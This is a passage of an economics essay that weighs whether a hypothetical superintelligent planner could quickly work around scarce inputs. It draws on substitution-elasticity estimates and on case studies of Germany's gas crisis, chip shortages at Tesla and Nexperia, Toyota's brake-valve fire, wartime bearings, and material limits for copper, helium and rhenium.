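The extra imports were the same input from different sellers. Nearly half came from Norway, and most of the rest was liquefied gas that European buyers got by outbidding other countries. Those purchases redirected gas to Europe without replacing any of the lost supply worldwide. Germany could not have done this if every country had been short of gas at once.

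The 20% cut in use was uneven across sectors. Households and small businesses used 17% less, probably in large part by turning down the heating and going without. Bachmann's group had counted on power stations to save 45%, but they saved only 2% because French nuclear plants were down and a drought had reduced hydropower. Industry used 26% less.

Mild weather explains little of this. Moll and colleagues still found the household savings after adjusting for temperature, and Ruhnau and co-authors estimated that total gas use in the second half of 2022 was 23% below the level expected for the weather. Storage was still about 65% full at the end of the winter, which left some margin for a colder one.

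Lost output explains a good deal more. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and glass fell by nearly 20%. These industries make up about 16% of industrial production, so their decline alone reduced the total by roughly 3%. Output in the rest of industry declined only slightly, partly because firms imported goods that took a lot of gas to make. BASF, for example, made much less ammonia at its main German site and more at its plants abroad, which protected its customers but moved the gas use to another country.

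Industry certainly replaced some gas, for example by switching glass-melting furnaces to fuel oil. The amount is uncertain because Moll and colleagues did not yet have figures for each industry's gas use. Industry's total gas use fell by 26%, while the output of energy-intensive industries fell by 20%. As a rough illustration, if those industries used all of industry's gas, they used only about 8% less per unit of output. If they used three quarters of it and made all the savings, the reduction was a little under a fifth. Some of that reduction came from shutting the production lines that used the most gas rather than from substitution. The test for a superintelligent planner is whether it could halve gas use per unit of output within a year, with no loss of useful output.

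GDP also understates the cost. Gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4%, and German real wages fell further in 2022 than in any year since 1950. As an illustration, if an input's share rises fourfold after its quantity falls 20%, the CES formula gives a σ of about 0.14. This is probably too low, since fear of worse shortages also pushed up the price, but it is far from 1.18. Japanese firms found other suppliers of parts within a year, but German firms still needed gas after a year.

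### Several years and more

There is less evidence over longer periods. The highest estimates come from Peter and Ruane, who used data on Indian manufacturing plants. According to Carvalho and colleagues, Peter and Ruane's 2020 draft puts σ between broad categories of materials at 4.7 to 8 over seven years. At a σ of 5, a 10% rise in the price of one material relative to another would eventually reduce its relative use by almost 40%. Substitution this easy is close to average-input production, or even beyond it.

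Prices can rise steeply before an industry adjusts to a shortage, as they did in 2010 for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. China mined nearly all of the world's supply at the time. It cut its export quotas, and its shipments to Japan stalled that September during a territorial dispute. Prices rose until the middle of 2011 and then fell back. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021), treat the episode as a successful market adjustment. Mines outside China expanded, and manufacturers used less of the scarcest metals or switched to motors without them.

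*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), by Laura Alfaro and co-authors, finds that China's restrictions led to a surge of rare-earth innovation in other countries, as measured by patents, and that exports rose in those countries' industries that depend on rare earths. It also estimates that rare earths are complements to other inputs, with a σ below 1. These results are consistent because the high price of an input that is hard to replace raises the reward for getting more out of each kilogram. Such an invention has the same effect as a larger supply of the scarce input and doesn't change σ. Coey found this kind of targeted redesign missing from Jones and Tonetti's model, although in this case it took human researchers years.

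### Why the estimates rise with time

| Time allowed | Inputs compared | σ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Japanese and other materials, US affiliates of Japanese firms | 0.2 | Boehm and colleagues |
| Six months | Japanese and other materials, other US firms | 0.42–0.62 | Boehm and colleagues |
| One year | Inputs from different suppliers, Japan | 1.18 | Carvalho and colleagues |
| Seven years | Broad categories of materials, India | 4.7–8 | Peter and Ruane |

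Some of the increase is what the Le Chatelier principle predicts, since firms can adjust in more ways when they have more time. Finding another supplier and waiting for contracts to expire takes months, while replacing machines and requalifying a changed product can take years. A firm will also pay for these changes only if it expects the shortage to last.

But no one has followed the same firms from the first month to the seventh year, so the table mixes the effect of time with other differences. The lowest figure is for companies that bought specialised parts from their own parent, while the Japanese study covers all kinds of firms. Differences in how broadly the studies group inputs probably have the opposite effect. Carvalho and colleagues expect broad groups of inputs to be harder to substitute for one another than narrow ones, which makes the Indian result more striking.

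The σ between materials as a group and capital and labour seems to rise much less over time. Boehm and colleagues found 0.03 after six months (with an upper limit of about 0.67), and Carvalho and colleagues found 0.60 after a year. Peter and Ruane's figure for India is also 0.6, and an American study by Oberfield and Raval gives an average of 0.78. Given time, manufacturers seem to get quite good at replacing one material with another, but they remain poor at replacing materials with more machines and more work. This matters for the growth scenarios because robots and computers are what become plentiful in them.

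### Small shortages and large ones

Germany had to manage with a fifth less gas in an otherwise unchanged economy, whereas in the growth scenarios all the other inputs double, and then double again. The German result has encouraged the view that economies cope with almost any shortage, but the CES formula gives very different answers for the two situations. These illustrative figures show the difference for an input that makes up 1% of total costs.

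| σ | Output lost if the input falls by 20% | Output if everything else doubles | Output if everything else is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 1.27 times | 1.27 times |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.93 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.98 times | 100 times |

With a σ of 0.05, the gas crisis would cause a moderate recession, but an economy with a fixed gas supply could never grow by more than 27%. With a σ of 0.2, the crisis would have little effect, and the economy could almost double once but could not double twice. A mild recession after a small shortage is therefore weak evidence about whether an economy could sustain a long boom. That depends on whether, before each doubling, σ rises or the economy learns to produce more with each unit of the input.

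In most of these episodes, only one input or region was disrupted, and everything else remained available at close to its normal price. A glassworks could burn oil, for example, because oil was still for sale. Building a million robots a month would require more reducers, motors, magnets and chips all at once. A manufacturer that eliminated reducers by using bigger motors would compete for magnets with every other manufacturer that had done the same. Estimates based on single shortages therefore probably overstate how easily manufacturers could replace inputs when many are scarce at once.

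These studies may understate how much redesign could help, because human engineers made all the responses in them. A planner that knew every workable recipe would have a higher σ than any firm studied, even before it invented anything.

### Whether faster design would bring the ten-year response forward

New designs played little part in the first year of any of these shocks. The American factories mostly waited for Japan to recover. Germany bought gas from other suppliers, imported ammonia and turned down the heating. Perhaps people needed more than a year to produce a usable design, in which case a planner that could produce one in a week could make redesign an option in the first year. Or perhaps faster design would have made little difference, because firms could not have built and approved anything new in time.

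Germany's experience with gas terminals supports the second reading. It had no terminals for liquefied gas when the war began and started planning them immediately. The technology was familiar and the project had government support, so the need for invention cannot have delayed it much. The first terminal still opened only on 17 December, almost ten months after the invasion, and by the end of March the new terminals had supplied only about 3% of normal consumption. A better planner might have shortened the delay, but probably by managing the work better rather than by inventing anything.

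A planner can shorten only the thinking, so fitting the ten-year response into one year would require thinking to account for nine of the ten years, unless the planner could run the physical steps in parallel. The replacement input would also have to be available to buy in large quantities, and the new design would have to run largely on existing machines. These conditions are most plausible for changes in software or for parts that several industries already make to similar specifications, and least plausible for a new material that needs its own mines and furnaces.

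A planner could gain more by foreseeing shortages. The firms in these studies had little or no warning, so they began to adjust only when the input was missing. A planner that foresaw a shortage of reducers three years ahead could complete three years of adjustment before the shortage began, without building anything faster than people do now. But an economy that doubles every year would be eight times as large by then, and the planner would have to predict which inputs would be scarce at that size, after its own redesigns had changed what everyone was buying.

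## How engineers have worked around missing parts

Individual cases show what engineers did to keep a production line running without a part it needed, how long it took and what they gave up. Estimates for whole economies give little idea of this. Much of the work in Tesla's response to the 2021 chip shortage was writing code, which a superintelligent planner could do almost instantly.

### Tesla and the chip shortage

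Carmakers cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, and by the time demand for cars recovered, chipmakers had sold the capacity to other customers. Many of the missing chips were microcontrollers, small single-chip computers that typically each control one part of a car, such as the windows, brakes or battery. A microcontroller's firmware, the program stored on it, reads sensors and switches motors directly, so engineers write it for a particular chip. Another maker's microcontroller may be just as powerful but have different memory, timers and pins, and the old firmware usually won't run on it. Engineers have to rewrite at least the code that deals with the hardware, and often change the circuit board too. They also have to test the new controller in the vehicle, because it exchanges messages with many others, and small differences in timing can cause faults that never appear on a workbench.

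Tesla's engineers worked around missing chips many times in a few months. In the first quarter of 2021, they switched to new microcontrollers while writing firmware for chips from new suppliers, according to Tesla's *Q1 2021 Update*. They were designing, developing and validating 19 new controller variants at the time of Tesla's *Q2 2021 Update*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that summer that writing the firmware had taken weeks, Utility Dive reported. Tesla built a record 206,421 cars in the second quarter, 14% more than in the first.

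Musk also listed finding the chips, integrating them with the vehicle and testing, but gave no times for these steps. Tesla didn't disclose how many replacement chips it used. The only recorded time is for writing firmware, the step a planner could shorten most. A planner that wrote firmware in an hour could have prepared a variant for every suitable microcontroller on the market instead of 19. This would have given Tesla more kinds of chip to choose from without increasing the number of chips for sale.

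Supply still limited output. Tesla said it was producing as much as available parts allowed, and Musk said that growth for the rest of the year would depend on "the slowest part in our supply chain", which fairly describes weakest-link production. The factories in California and Shanghai had a nominal capacity of 950,000 of Tesla's two main models a year. In the second quarter they ran at about 86% of that, though parts shortages did not account for the whole gap. Tesla had to stop some factories briefly, including its Fremont, California, factory for two days in February. It also warned that further workarounds "may be difficult to sustain", according to Utility Dive.

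Tesla kept car production up partly by making less of other things. It put cars ahead of the Powerwall, a home battery, and for a time sold Powerwalls only to customers who also bought solar panels. It postponed its Semi truck to 2022, citing a shortage of battery cells and wider supply problems. Tesla also left a backup control unit out of the steering of some cars built in Shanghai to meet its targets for the end of 2021, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed employees and internal messages and described in *Tesla Quietly Removed Steering Components From New Cars Over Chip Shortage* (Stumpf, 2022). The driver could still steer through a mechanical link, so the backup would matter mainly for a car that steers itself. Other cars arrived without some of their USB ports.

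By July 2022 Tesla had moved from substitution to redesign. Its engineers had rewritten software so that one chip sometimes did two jobs, and Musk told investors that "we had more chips than we needed", according to Utility Dive. Tesla was buying about 1,600 different silicon parts from 43 companies at the time, so its engineers had many parts they could try to combine. But neither Musk nor his colleagues said how many chips per car this saved, and the work came more than a year after the shortage began, so it isn't clear that Tesla came close to halving its use of a scarce chip within a year.

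In 2021 Tesla also began removing radar from its cars in some regions and relying on cameras. It credited better software rather than the shortage, but this is the clearest example in its reports of software replacing a physical part. Tesla said it could do this because it had collected enough data from more than a million cars with radar. A planner would need that data or a very good way of predicting it.

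### Why other carmakers could not do the same

Ford expected to lose 1.1 million vehicles in 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated the whole industry's loss at 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue.

Most carmakers had much less control over their software than Tesla did. They bought complete control units from suppliers such as Bosch, with the supplier's firmware already installed. Changing the microcontroller required the supplier's programmers to rewrite the code and the carmaker to approve the new unit, and the same programmers were getting similar requests from other carmakers. Tesla noted that firmware updates were still rare in the industry. Carmakers have been changing this slowly. Vimal (2026) reports in *Volkswagen selects NXP for SDV microcontrollers* that Volkswagen has chosen microcontrollers for a new design in which software controls more of the car. It plans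 the first vehicle for 2027, six years after the shortage.

Tesla's small size probably also helped. Ford's expected production loss alone was almost three times the number of cars Tesla built in the first half of 2021, and the industry's loss equaled more than nine years of Tesla's production at that summer's rate. A small buyer can get by on a quantity of chips that would make no difference to a large one. If Ford and every other carmaker could have rewritten firmware in weeks, they would all have been looking for the same replacement microcontrollers. The record doesn't show how much of Tesla's success was due to its software and how much to its size.

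### Nexperia's simple chips

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips for cars and industrial equipment. These chips are cheap and have no firmware, so they should be among the easiest parts to replace. S&P Global considers them much easier to substitute than microcontrollers. Infineon and Onsemi, for example, make similar diodes. Nexperia had only about 5% of the market for such automotive parts by revenue, but a much larger share by number of parts, according to S&P Global (2025).

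In September 2025 the Dutch government, citing national security, restricted Chinese owner Wingtech's control over the chipmaker Nexperia. Nexperia made its silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that cut up the wafers and packaged the chips. China restricted exports from that plant. On 9 October Nexperia told customers it could no longer guarantee deliveries, and later that month its headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

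Within two weeks, Volkswagen was preparing to halt production of two models in Germany, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia fallout threatens automobile production as Japanese carmakers warn of supply disruptions*. Suppliers in Bavaria expected to put workers on short time, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. Bosch looked for other sources and technical alternatives but told reporters it might still have to adjust production at individual plants (Claims Journal, 2025).

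Approval caused more of the delay than design did. A supplier that wanted to use another maker's diode had to propose the change to the carmaker, and the new part had to meet automotive test standards. Volkswagen found a substitute supplier within weeks, but Yole Group's *Under the hood* attributes this "unprecedented speed" to a plan the company had prepared after the previous shortage. Other firms used distributors' stocks while they qualified replacements. Some carmakers avoided the need for a new part by buying wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipping them to its Chinese unit themselves, according to Automotive Logistics' *Carmakers take matters into their own hands to address Nexperia semiconductor shortage*.

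The Chinese unit took longer to replace the wafers. 3DTested's *Nexperia China seeks new wafer suppliers amid legal standoff with Dutch parent* reports that it began looking for other sources in the last quarter of 2025, and that Wingtech expected to finish validating Chinese suppliers in the first half of 2026. The unit's head said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that it introduced a new process at the end of March and gradually reached risk production, which is production before qualification is complete, in July and August. Getting to that stage took about nine months from the start of the search, for some of the simplest chips in a car. The new process uses larger wafers, each yielding 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips, and the unit has cut some of its prices, so the workaround may turn out better than what it replaced.

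By December 2026, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had written off $1.18 billion, mostly because it had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, and had arranged alternative supplies through its own plants and outside contractors (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). It is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Each half of the company has spent a year replacing the capacity it lost, although together they had all the factories they needed from the start.

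### Toyota's brake valves

Some workarounds have been much faster. Early on 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines of Aisin Seiki, Toyota's only supplier of proportioning valves. These valves, each about the size of a cigarette packet, limit the pressure on the rear brakes to help prevent skidding. Aisin had been making 32,500 a day on special-purpose machines that could take months to replace, and only two or three days' worth were in stock. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with managers at Toyota, Aisin and four other suppliers.

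Aisin started faxing its drawings to other firms the day after the fire. About 70 firms eventually made valves on machining centres, general-purpose machines that can drill and mill many kinds of parts. Most had never made this valve, and one firm that helped, Brother Industries, made sewing machines and had never made a car part. The drawings left out details that a beginner needed, and Aisin couldn't help much because its expertise was in making valves on the machines it had just lost. Each firm had to work out its own method, and at least two small workshops made their own drills.

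The first replacement valves came on 4 February from Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees. Denso, the largest supplier in Toyota's group, delivered a prototype early the next morning and was in volume production that evening. Nearly all of the group's assembly plants were closed on 4 and 5 February. By the 10th they were making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later they reached the planned 15,500. Aisin was then making less than a tenth of the valves, and it didn't get back to making nearly all of them until the end of March.

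Making the valves on machines not designed for the job was expensive. Denso used about 40 machining centres to make at most 2,200 valves a day, and matching Aisin's old output at that rate would have taken about 600 machining centres. Denso's costs came to more than 300 million yen. Running at full speed every day until it stopped on 10 March, it could have made only about 73,000 valves, so each must have cost over 4,000 yen, compared with a normal price of 770 to 1,400 yen. For Toyota, this was still much cheaper than leaving its plants closed.

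Approval was easy because the valve didn't change. Aisin checked each firm's prototype, then checked and assembled the parts that arrived, so it kept control of both the design and the final inspection. A new kind of valve would have needed far more testing, however quickly someone designed it.

The source of this capacity is less obvious, since Toyota's plants had been running at full capacity with heavy overtime. Denso made room by sending some of its other work to outside firms. The stoppage presumably freed capacity too, since suppliers couldn't deliver their usual parts while the assembly plants were closed. Weakest-link production can help in this way. When one part runs out, the machines that make everything else become idle, and some of them may be able to make the missing part. This works only if the idle machines are general enough, because a line that only assembles cameras couldn't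 cut gears.

### German ball bearings

German arms makers managed without a large part of their ball-bearing supply in 1943. Plants around Schweinfurt, in Bavaria, made about half of the country's bearings. American bombers attacked them on 17 August, and by September their output had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. If production elsewhere stayed the same, Germany had lost about a third of its supply. The Americans attacked again in October but lost 62 of their 228 planes, and they did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

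The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) used the bearing industry's own records to trace its recovery. The government gave one official unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials, and began dispersing the industry. The machines had survived much better than the buildings. Arms makers drew on substantial stocks and redesigned their equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could. Bearing production had returned to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

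The redesign was easier than Allied planners had expected because, as the economist Mancur Olson later argued, many of the ball bearings had never been necessary. A plain bearing, in which a shaft simply turns inside a sleeve, would do in many places, and using it there left more ball bearings for the machines that needed them. According to a VoxEU column on his work, Olson concluded that particular uses of a good are essential, rather than the good itself. He also criticised the models Allied analysts used to choose targets because they allowed only one fixed recipe for each product.

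The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the German economy withstood bombing because it had been mobilised so poorly. German industry had plenty of machinery, but much of it was partly idle and a good deal of it ran only one shift a day. A well-run war economy would have had less spare capacity to fall back on.

### What made these workarounds possible

| Case | Replacement | Source of capacity | Who could approve the change | What it cost |
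|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | Other microcontrollers | Chips already on sale | Tesla | Fewer Powerwalls, some missing features |
| Nexperia, 2025–26 | Similar chips, Chinese wafers | Other chipmakers | Suppliers and carmakers together | Production stops, a duplicated supply chain |
| Aisin, 1997 | The same valve from other machines | About 70 other firms | Aisin | Very expensive valves, two days of near-total shutdown |
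| Schweinfurt, 1943–44 | Other bearings, rebuilt plants | Stocks and underused machines | Arms makers and government | Simpler bearings in some uses |

In each of these cases, someone was already making a substitute or, for the brake valves, other firms already had machines that could make the original, and nobody invented a new component. Every recovery relied on spare capacity or capacity taken from less urgent work. Recoveries were fastest when one organisation had authority over the design. Nexperia's customers could choose from nearly identical parts, but needed several firms to agree before using them. Buyers also had to accept something worse or more expensive for a while.

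Human engineers met these conditions partly by luck, and these cases are well known partly because they went well. Ford's engineers presumably tried hard too. A superintelligent planner could provide some of the conditions but not others. A government could give it authority over every design in a special economic zone, and it could probably find which features people would miss least. It could also identify more substitutes than anyone has so far. But it couldn't rely on a part already being in production if no one had been making it, and it couldn't create spare machines by thinking alone.

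### When everyone needs the same spare capacity

The main objection to using past workarounds as evidence for very fast growth is that such workarounds use slack, meaning stocks, idle machines and output that others can spare. Like Germany's extra gas imports, they depend on others not being short at the same time, but in a general expansion every producer would be short.

Suppose ten firms each use 100 chips a month, and makers of a compatible chip could supply another 150 a month in total (illustrative figures). If one firm wants to double its output, it can get the 100 extra chips it needs. If all ten want to double, they need 1,000 more, and the spare chips let them grow by only 15%. Better firmware would therefore help one firm acting alone much more than it would help all ten together. The 15% increase is available only once, because it uses up the spare supply.

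Late in the Second World War, Germany used up nearly all its spare fuel and nitrogen. In the spring of 1944 its synthetic fuel plants, built to substitute for the natural oil it lacked, were making about 310,000 tons a month. Bombing cut this to 17,000 tons by September. The government sent as many as 350,000 workers to repair and disperse the plants, but they were too large and complex to disperse easily. Stocks were practically exhausted within six months, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The same plants supplied much of Germany's nitrogen, which was needed for both farming and explosives. Explosives production held up at first because the government cut the farmers' share of the nitrogen from 54% to a planned 25%, and then to nothing. After that, production fell, and the army received shells filled partly with rock salt.

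The comparison with ball bearings isn't perfect, because the bombers kept coming back to the oil plants. But the war economies as a whole followed a similar pattern. Harrison and Voth write that Britain and Germany coped with economic warfare by shifting the burden onto civilians. In Germany, this worked until civilians could bear no more and war production began to fall.

Something similar may be starting in the chip industry. In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed". Some of its competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to more profitable products for AI data centres, and robotics demand was also taking up capacity, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). The rivals that carmakers had turned to a year earlier now had other customers.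 This expansion is much milder than those in the growth scenarios, but it has already used up some of the spare capacity that the car industry relied on.

The humanoid robot industry is still small enough to benefit from slack, much as Tesla was. Its output could double almost five times from the 2025 level on the present supply of planetary reducers, if other buyers gave up their share. Using strain wave gears in the same joints as well, and taking all that suppliers make, would allow a little over two more doublings, even ignoring the gears that the other joints need. Making a million humanoids a month would still take nearly five times as many gears, and by then the makers of industrial robots, which the expansion would also depend on, would have none. So slack could support very fast growth in a small industry for several years, but that growth would be weak evidence that it could continue.

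### Whether a planner could use slack better

The best reply to this objection is that markets and wartime governments wasted a lot of the slack they had. Nexperia's customers ran short while wafers were available in Hamburg and a packaging plant in Dongguan. A planner with authority over both would have had no shortage to work around. During the same dispute, the German car industry's association proposed a platform, run by a neutral third party, where companies could tell one another which chips they had available. It first had to check with the cartel office, which raised no fundamental objection, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia warns of China chip risks* (2025). A planner that already knew every firm's stocks wouldn't need such a platform.

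Wartime Germany provides evidence for this too. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributed what German officials saw as a steel bottleneck partly to inefficient allocation and to hoarding by firms. After heavy raids on aircraft factories in early 1944, a special staff took over production, found unused capacity, and reduced the number of aircraft types. Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942, though the staff may have sacrificed some quality and spare parts. Management alone produced these large gains, and a superintelligent planner should be able to do better than Albert Speer's ministry.

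But authority can't come from intelligence alone. The Nexperia dispute was between two governments, each with its own reasons for what it did. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China each have their own superintelligence, and a better planner on each side wouldn't necessarily make either more willing to share. The people whose slack the planner uses also have to accept losing it. German farmers had no choice about losing their nitrogen, but in a democracy, car buyers and homeowners might object if robot factories took their chips.

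Even perfect allocation would give only a one-off gain. If half of all reducers are in machines that could do without them, moving every new reducer to the other uses would double the supply for those uses. An economy that doubles in a year would use up that gain in a year.

A planner could also create slack on purpose by building more general-purpose machines than it expected to need. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of the capital in Binder's model economy stood idle as a reserve, and growth slowed in proportion, each doubling would take only about a month longer. The reserve would be most useful against a surprise affecting one part at a time, as in the Aisin fire, and much less useful against a part that was scarce because the whole economy was growing, since general-purpose machines are slow. Denso's machining centres made about 55 valves a day each, which was enough to keep Toyota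 going for six weeks while Aisin repaired the machines that could make them quickly.

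## Where material properties limit substitution

Factories can often make a missing part on other machines, but only if they have a suitable material. In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2015) studied how often one material could replace another. They examined 62 metals and metalloids (elements with properties between those of metals and nonmetals). For each element, they listed enough of its main uses in 2008 to cover at least 80% of the tonnage, which usually took three to five uses. They then used published research and interviews with materials scientists and product designers to pick the best substitute for each use, even if it was a bad one, and rated its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

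These ratings count as 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 on a scale from 0, where every major use has an exemplary substitute, to 100, where no use has even an adequate one. For example, half of all tungsten goes into cemented carbides, very hard materials for cutting and mining tools, for which boron nitride is an adequate substitute (62.5). Another 32% goes into filaments and electrodes, tool steels and turbine parts, for which molybdenum or its alloys with nickel are good substitutes (37.5). The remaining uses are too varied to rate. Weighting the ratings by tonnage gives tungsten a score of (50 × 62.5 + 32 × 37.5) ÷ 82, or about 53.

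None of the 62 elements has exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. For a dozen of them, the best substitutes are inadequate or don't seem to exist. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead have no good substitutes across their main uses. Substitutes are also poor for rhenium, rhodium and several rare earths, including dysprosium, but better for aluminium and zinc. The best replacement for a rare earth or a platinum-group metal is usually another metal from the same group, so a shortage of one would probably affect both.

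Graedel and colleagues conclude that a higher price for a material often fails to produce a substitute, because no suitable one is available. Peter and Ruane's estimates, by contrast, suggested that Indian factories could substitute very easily between broad categories of material over seven years. Both findings can be right, since factories can replace steel with plastic in many products but have no replacement for the rhenium in a turbine blade.

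### Physical limits and unexplored options

A bad rating means experts knew of no substitute that would do the same job well. The rating is an average over several uses, so a badly rated metal may still be easy to replace in some of them. It also reflects only the substitutes known at the time.

Graedel and colleagues mention two shortages that engineers got around by developing a different material instead of swapping one metal for another. After a civil war in Zaire cut the cobalt supply in the 1970s, General Motors and other laboratories developed excellent magnets without cobalt. Those magnets contained neodymium, a rare earth, so the rare earth shortage of 2010 affected them. When rhenium was scarce, General Electric developed turbine alloys that contain little or none of it.

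A physical limit applies to every design that works in a given way. Researchers can usually calculate the limit from theory, or show that they have identified every candidate. An unexplored option is a material or design that theory allows but nobody has made work. A superintelligent planner can avoid a physical limit only by finding a different way to do the job, but it might turn many unexplored options into working designs.

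Alloys offer many unexplored options, with more than 550,000 ways to choose four elements from the 62, even before deciding on the proportions. *Identifying rhenium substitute candidate multiprincipal-element alloys from electronic structure and thermodynamic criteria*, by Van De Walle, Sabisch and colleagues, describes a search for a cheaper replacement for rhenium in rocket nozzles. The researchers used a simple rule that balances cost against the average number of valence electrons, the outer electrons that bind atoms together, and arrived at mixtures of molybdenum, ruthenium, tantalum and tungsten. AI could screen such mixtures much faster, but someone still has to make a nozzle from one and test-fire it. Ruthenium is also a rare platinum-group metal, so the new alloy could face a shortage too.

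### Aluminium instead of copper

Copper has one of the worst substitutability ratings among the common metals, yet aluminium already replaces it in many uses. A wire's resistance is its length divided by the product of its cross-sectional area and conductivity. Electrical-grade aluminium conducts about 61% as well as copper (roughly 35 million siemens per metre, compared with 58 million), so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. But aluminium has less than a third of copper's density, so the thicker wire weighs about half as much.

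Aluminium wire suits overhead power lines, where weight matters and there is plenty of room. It is much less suitable for motors, because the wire has to fit into slots in the steel. Replacing copper with aluminium in the same slots raises the resistance by 64%. To keep the motor from getting hotter, the current must fall by about 22%, and in most permanent-magnet motors the torque falls with it. A designer can make the slots larger instead, but then the motor needs more steel and takes up more space.

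Joints are the other difficulty. Aluminium exposed to air quickly forms a thin layer of oxide that conducts very badly. The metal also slowly deforms under the pressure of a screw, and it expands more than copper when it warms up, so a connection can loosen a little each time the current goes on and off. A loose joint has more resistance, so it gets hotter and loosens further. This started fires in some American houses from the 1960s and 1970s. Aluminium also corrodes where it touches copper in damp conditions. Electricians can reliably prevent all of these problems with measures such as special connectors, plated contacts and welded joints, but someone has to make the extra parts and install them correctly.

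Aluminium is a good substitute for copper in power lines but a poor one in compact motors, so a planner would have to decide use by use. About half a tonne of aluminium can replace a tonne of copper wire, and the world makes more than twice as much aluminium as copper. The electricity needed to smelt aluminium is a bigger problem than the amount of metal required, because electricity generation is slow to expand in Binder's model.

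Silver is the only metal that conducts electricity better than copper at room temperature, and only slightly. Known superconductors, which carry current with no resistance, work only when they are very cold. No known law rules out a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but physicists have looked for decades without finding one.

### MRI scanners with less than a litre of helium

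Helium became scarce in March 2026, when Iranian missile strikes shut down a complex in Qatar that produced about 30% of the world's supply. Prices doubled and American distributors began rationing, according to Imaging Technology News' *Helium Crisis Presents Potential MRI Challenges* (2026). Russia has restricted its exports until the end of 2027, and the plant in Qatar may take years to return to full capacity. By the time the United States put helium on its list of critical materials in October, China had also restricted exports, according to Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026).

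Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners use helium to keep their magnets cold. The magnet coils are usually made of niobium-titanium, which becomes superconducting below 9.4 kelvin (about −264 °C). In a conventional scanner, the coils sit in about 1,500 litres of liquid helium at 4 kelvin, and older models lose a litre or two a day. *Helium-free MRI systems* (Friebe, 2026) describes a newer design in which refrigerators draw the heat out through solid metal. It needs only a few litres of helium, sealed in for the life of the magnet. One Siemens Healthineers model uses 0.7 litres. The images are just as good, and the magnet weighs about half as much because it no longer needs a large pressure vessel.

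A sealed magnet is less tolerant of power cuts, however. Hundreds of litres of liquid helium can keep a magnet cold for days after its refrigerator fails, but a sealed magnet has much less in reserve. Siemens therefore added electronics that switch the field off safely before the coils warm up. Friebe warns that this could be a serious problem where the power often fails for more than six hours, and thinks some hospitals may still be better off buying an old-fashioned magnet.

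Siemens took more than a decade to develop a scanner that needs little helium. In *MAGNETOM Free.Max*, Calvert, who led product innovation for the company's magnets, dates the research programme to 2008. The team built half-scale magnets and then a full-size demonstrator. In 2014 the demonstrator performed as well in a scanner as a conventional magnet. Product development ran from 2016 to 2020 and resulted in a scanner with a field of 0.55 tesla, about a third of the usual 1.5. Siemens presented its first 1.5-tesla scanner with 0.7 litres of helium in 2024 (Siemens Healthineers, 2024). Its competitor Philips had sold sealed 1.5-tesla scanners since 2018. In 2025 Philips unveiled a 3-tesla version with 7 litres of helium, but said that its availability "cannot be ensured" (Philips, 2025).

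A planner could have skipped much of this work, since some of it went into concepts that the final product didn't use. But the Siemens magnet takes up to two weeks to cool from room temperature, so a single prototype could complete only about 26 full cooldowns a year.

The new scanners have done little for the present shortage. Philips has installed more than 2,000 of them and estimates that they have saved over six million litres of helium (RAD Magazine, *Philips unveils first helium-free 3.0T MRI platform*). But replacing the old scanners could take more than 20 years because they last so long, according to *The role of industrial actors in the circular economy* (Cimprich, Young and colleagues, 2022). Medical imaging accounts for only about a fifth of helium demand, so even replacing every scanner at once wouldn't have made up for the loss of Qatar's output.

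Old machines matter less in a very fast expansion. If the number of scanners doubled every year, half of them would always be less than a year old, so the amount of helium each new scanner needs would matter most. The sealed magnet cuts that amount by far more than the target of half, but it missed the one-year deadline by at least a decade.

### Turbine blades with half the rhenium

Rhenium lets the nickel alloys in jet engines run hotter. A turbine blade spins fast in very hot gas, and the metal gradually stretches under the load, which is called creep. Rhenium atoms are large and move slowly through nickel, which reduces creep. The first generation of single-crystal blades contained no rhenium, and the second and third generations used increasing amounts to withstand higher temperatures.

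The supply of rhenium barely responds to its price because nobody opens a mine to get it. Rhenium is a by-product of molybdenum, and some of that molybdenum is a by-product of copper. Cimprich and colleagues put world production at about 50 tonnes a year, with about 80% going into these alloys. The price rose tenfold in the late 2000s, to over $10,000 a kilogram in 2008.

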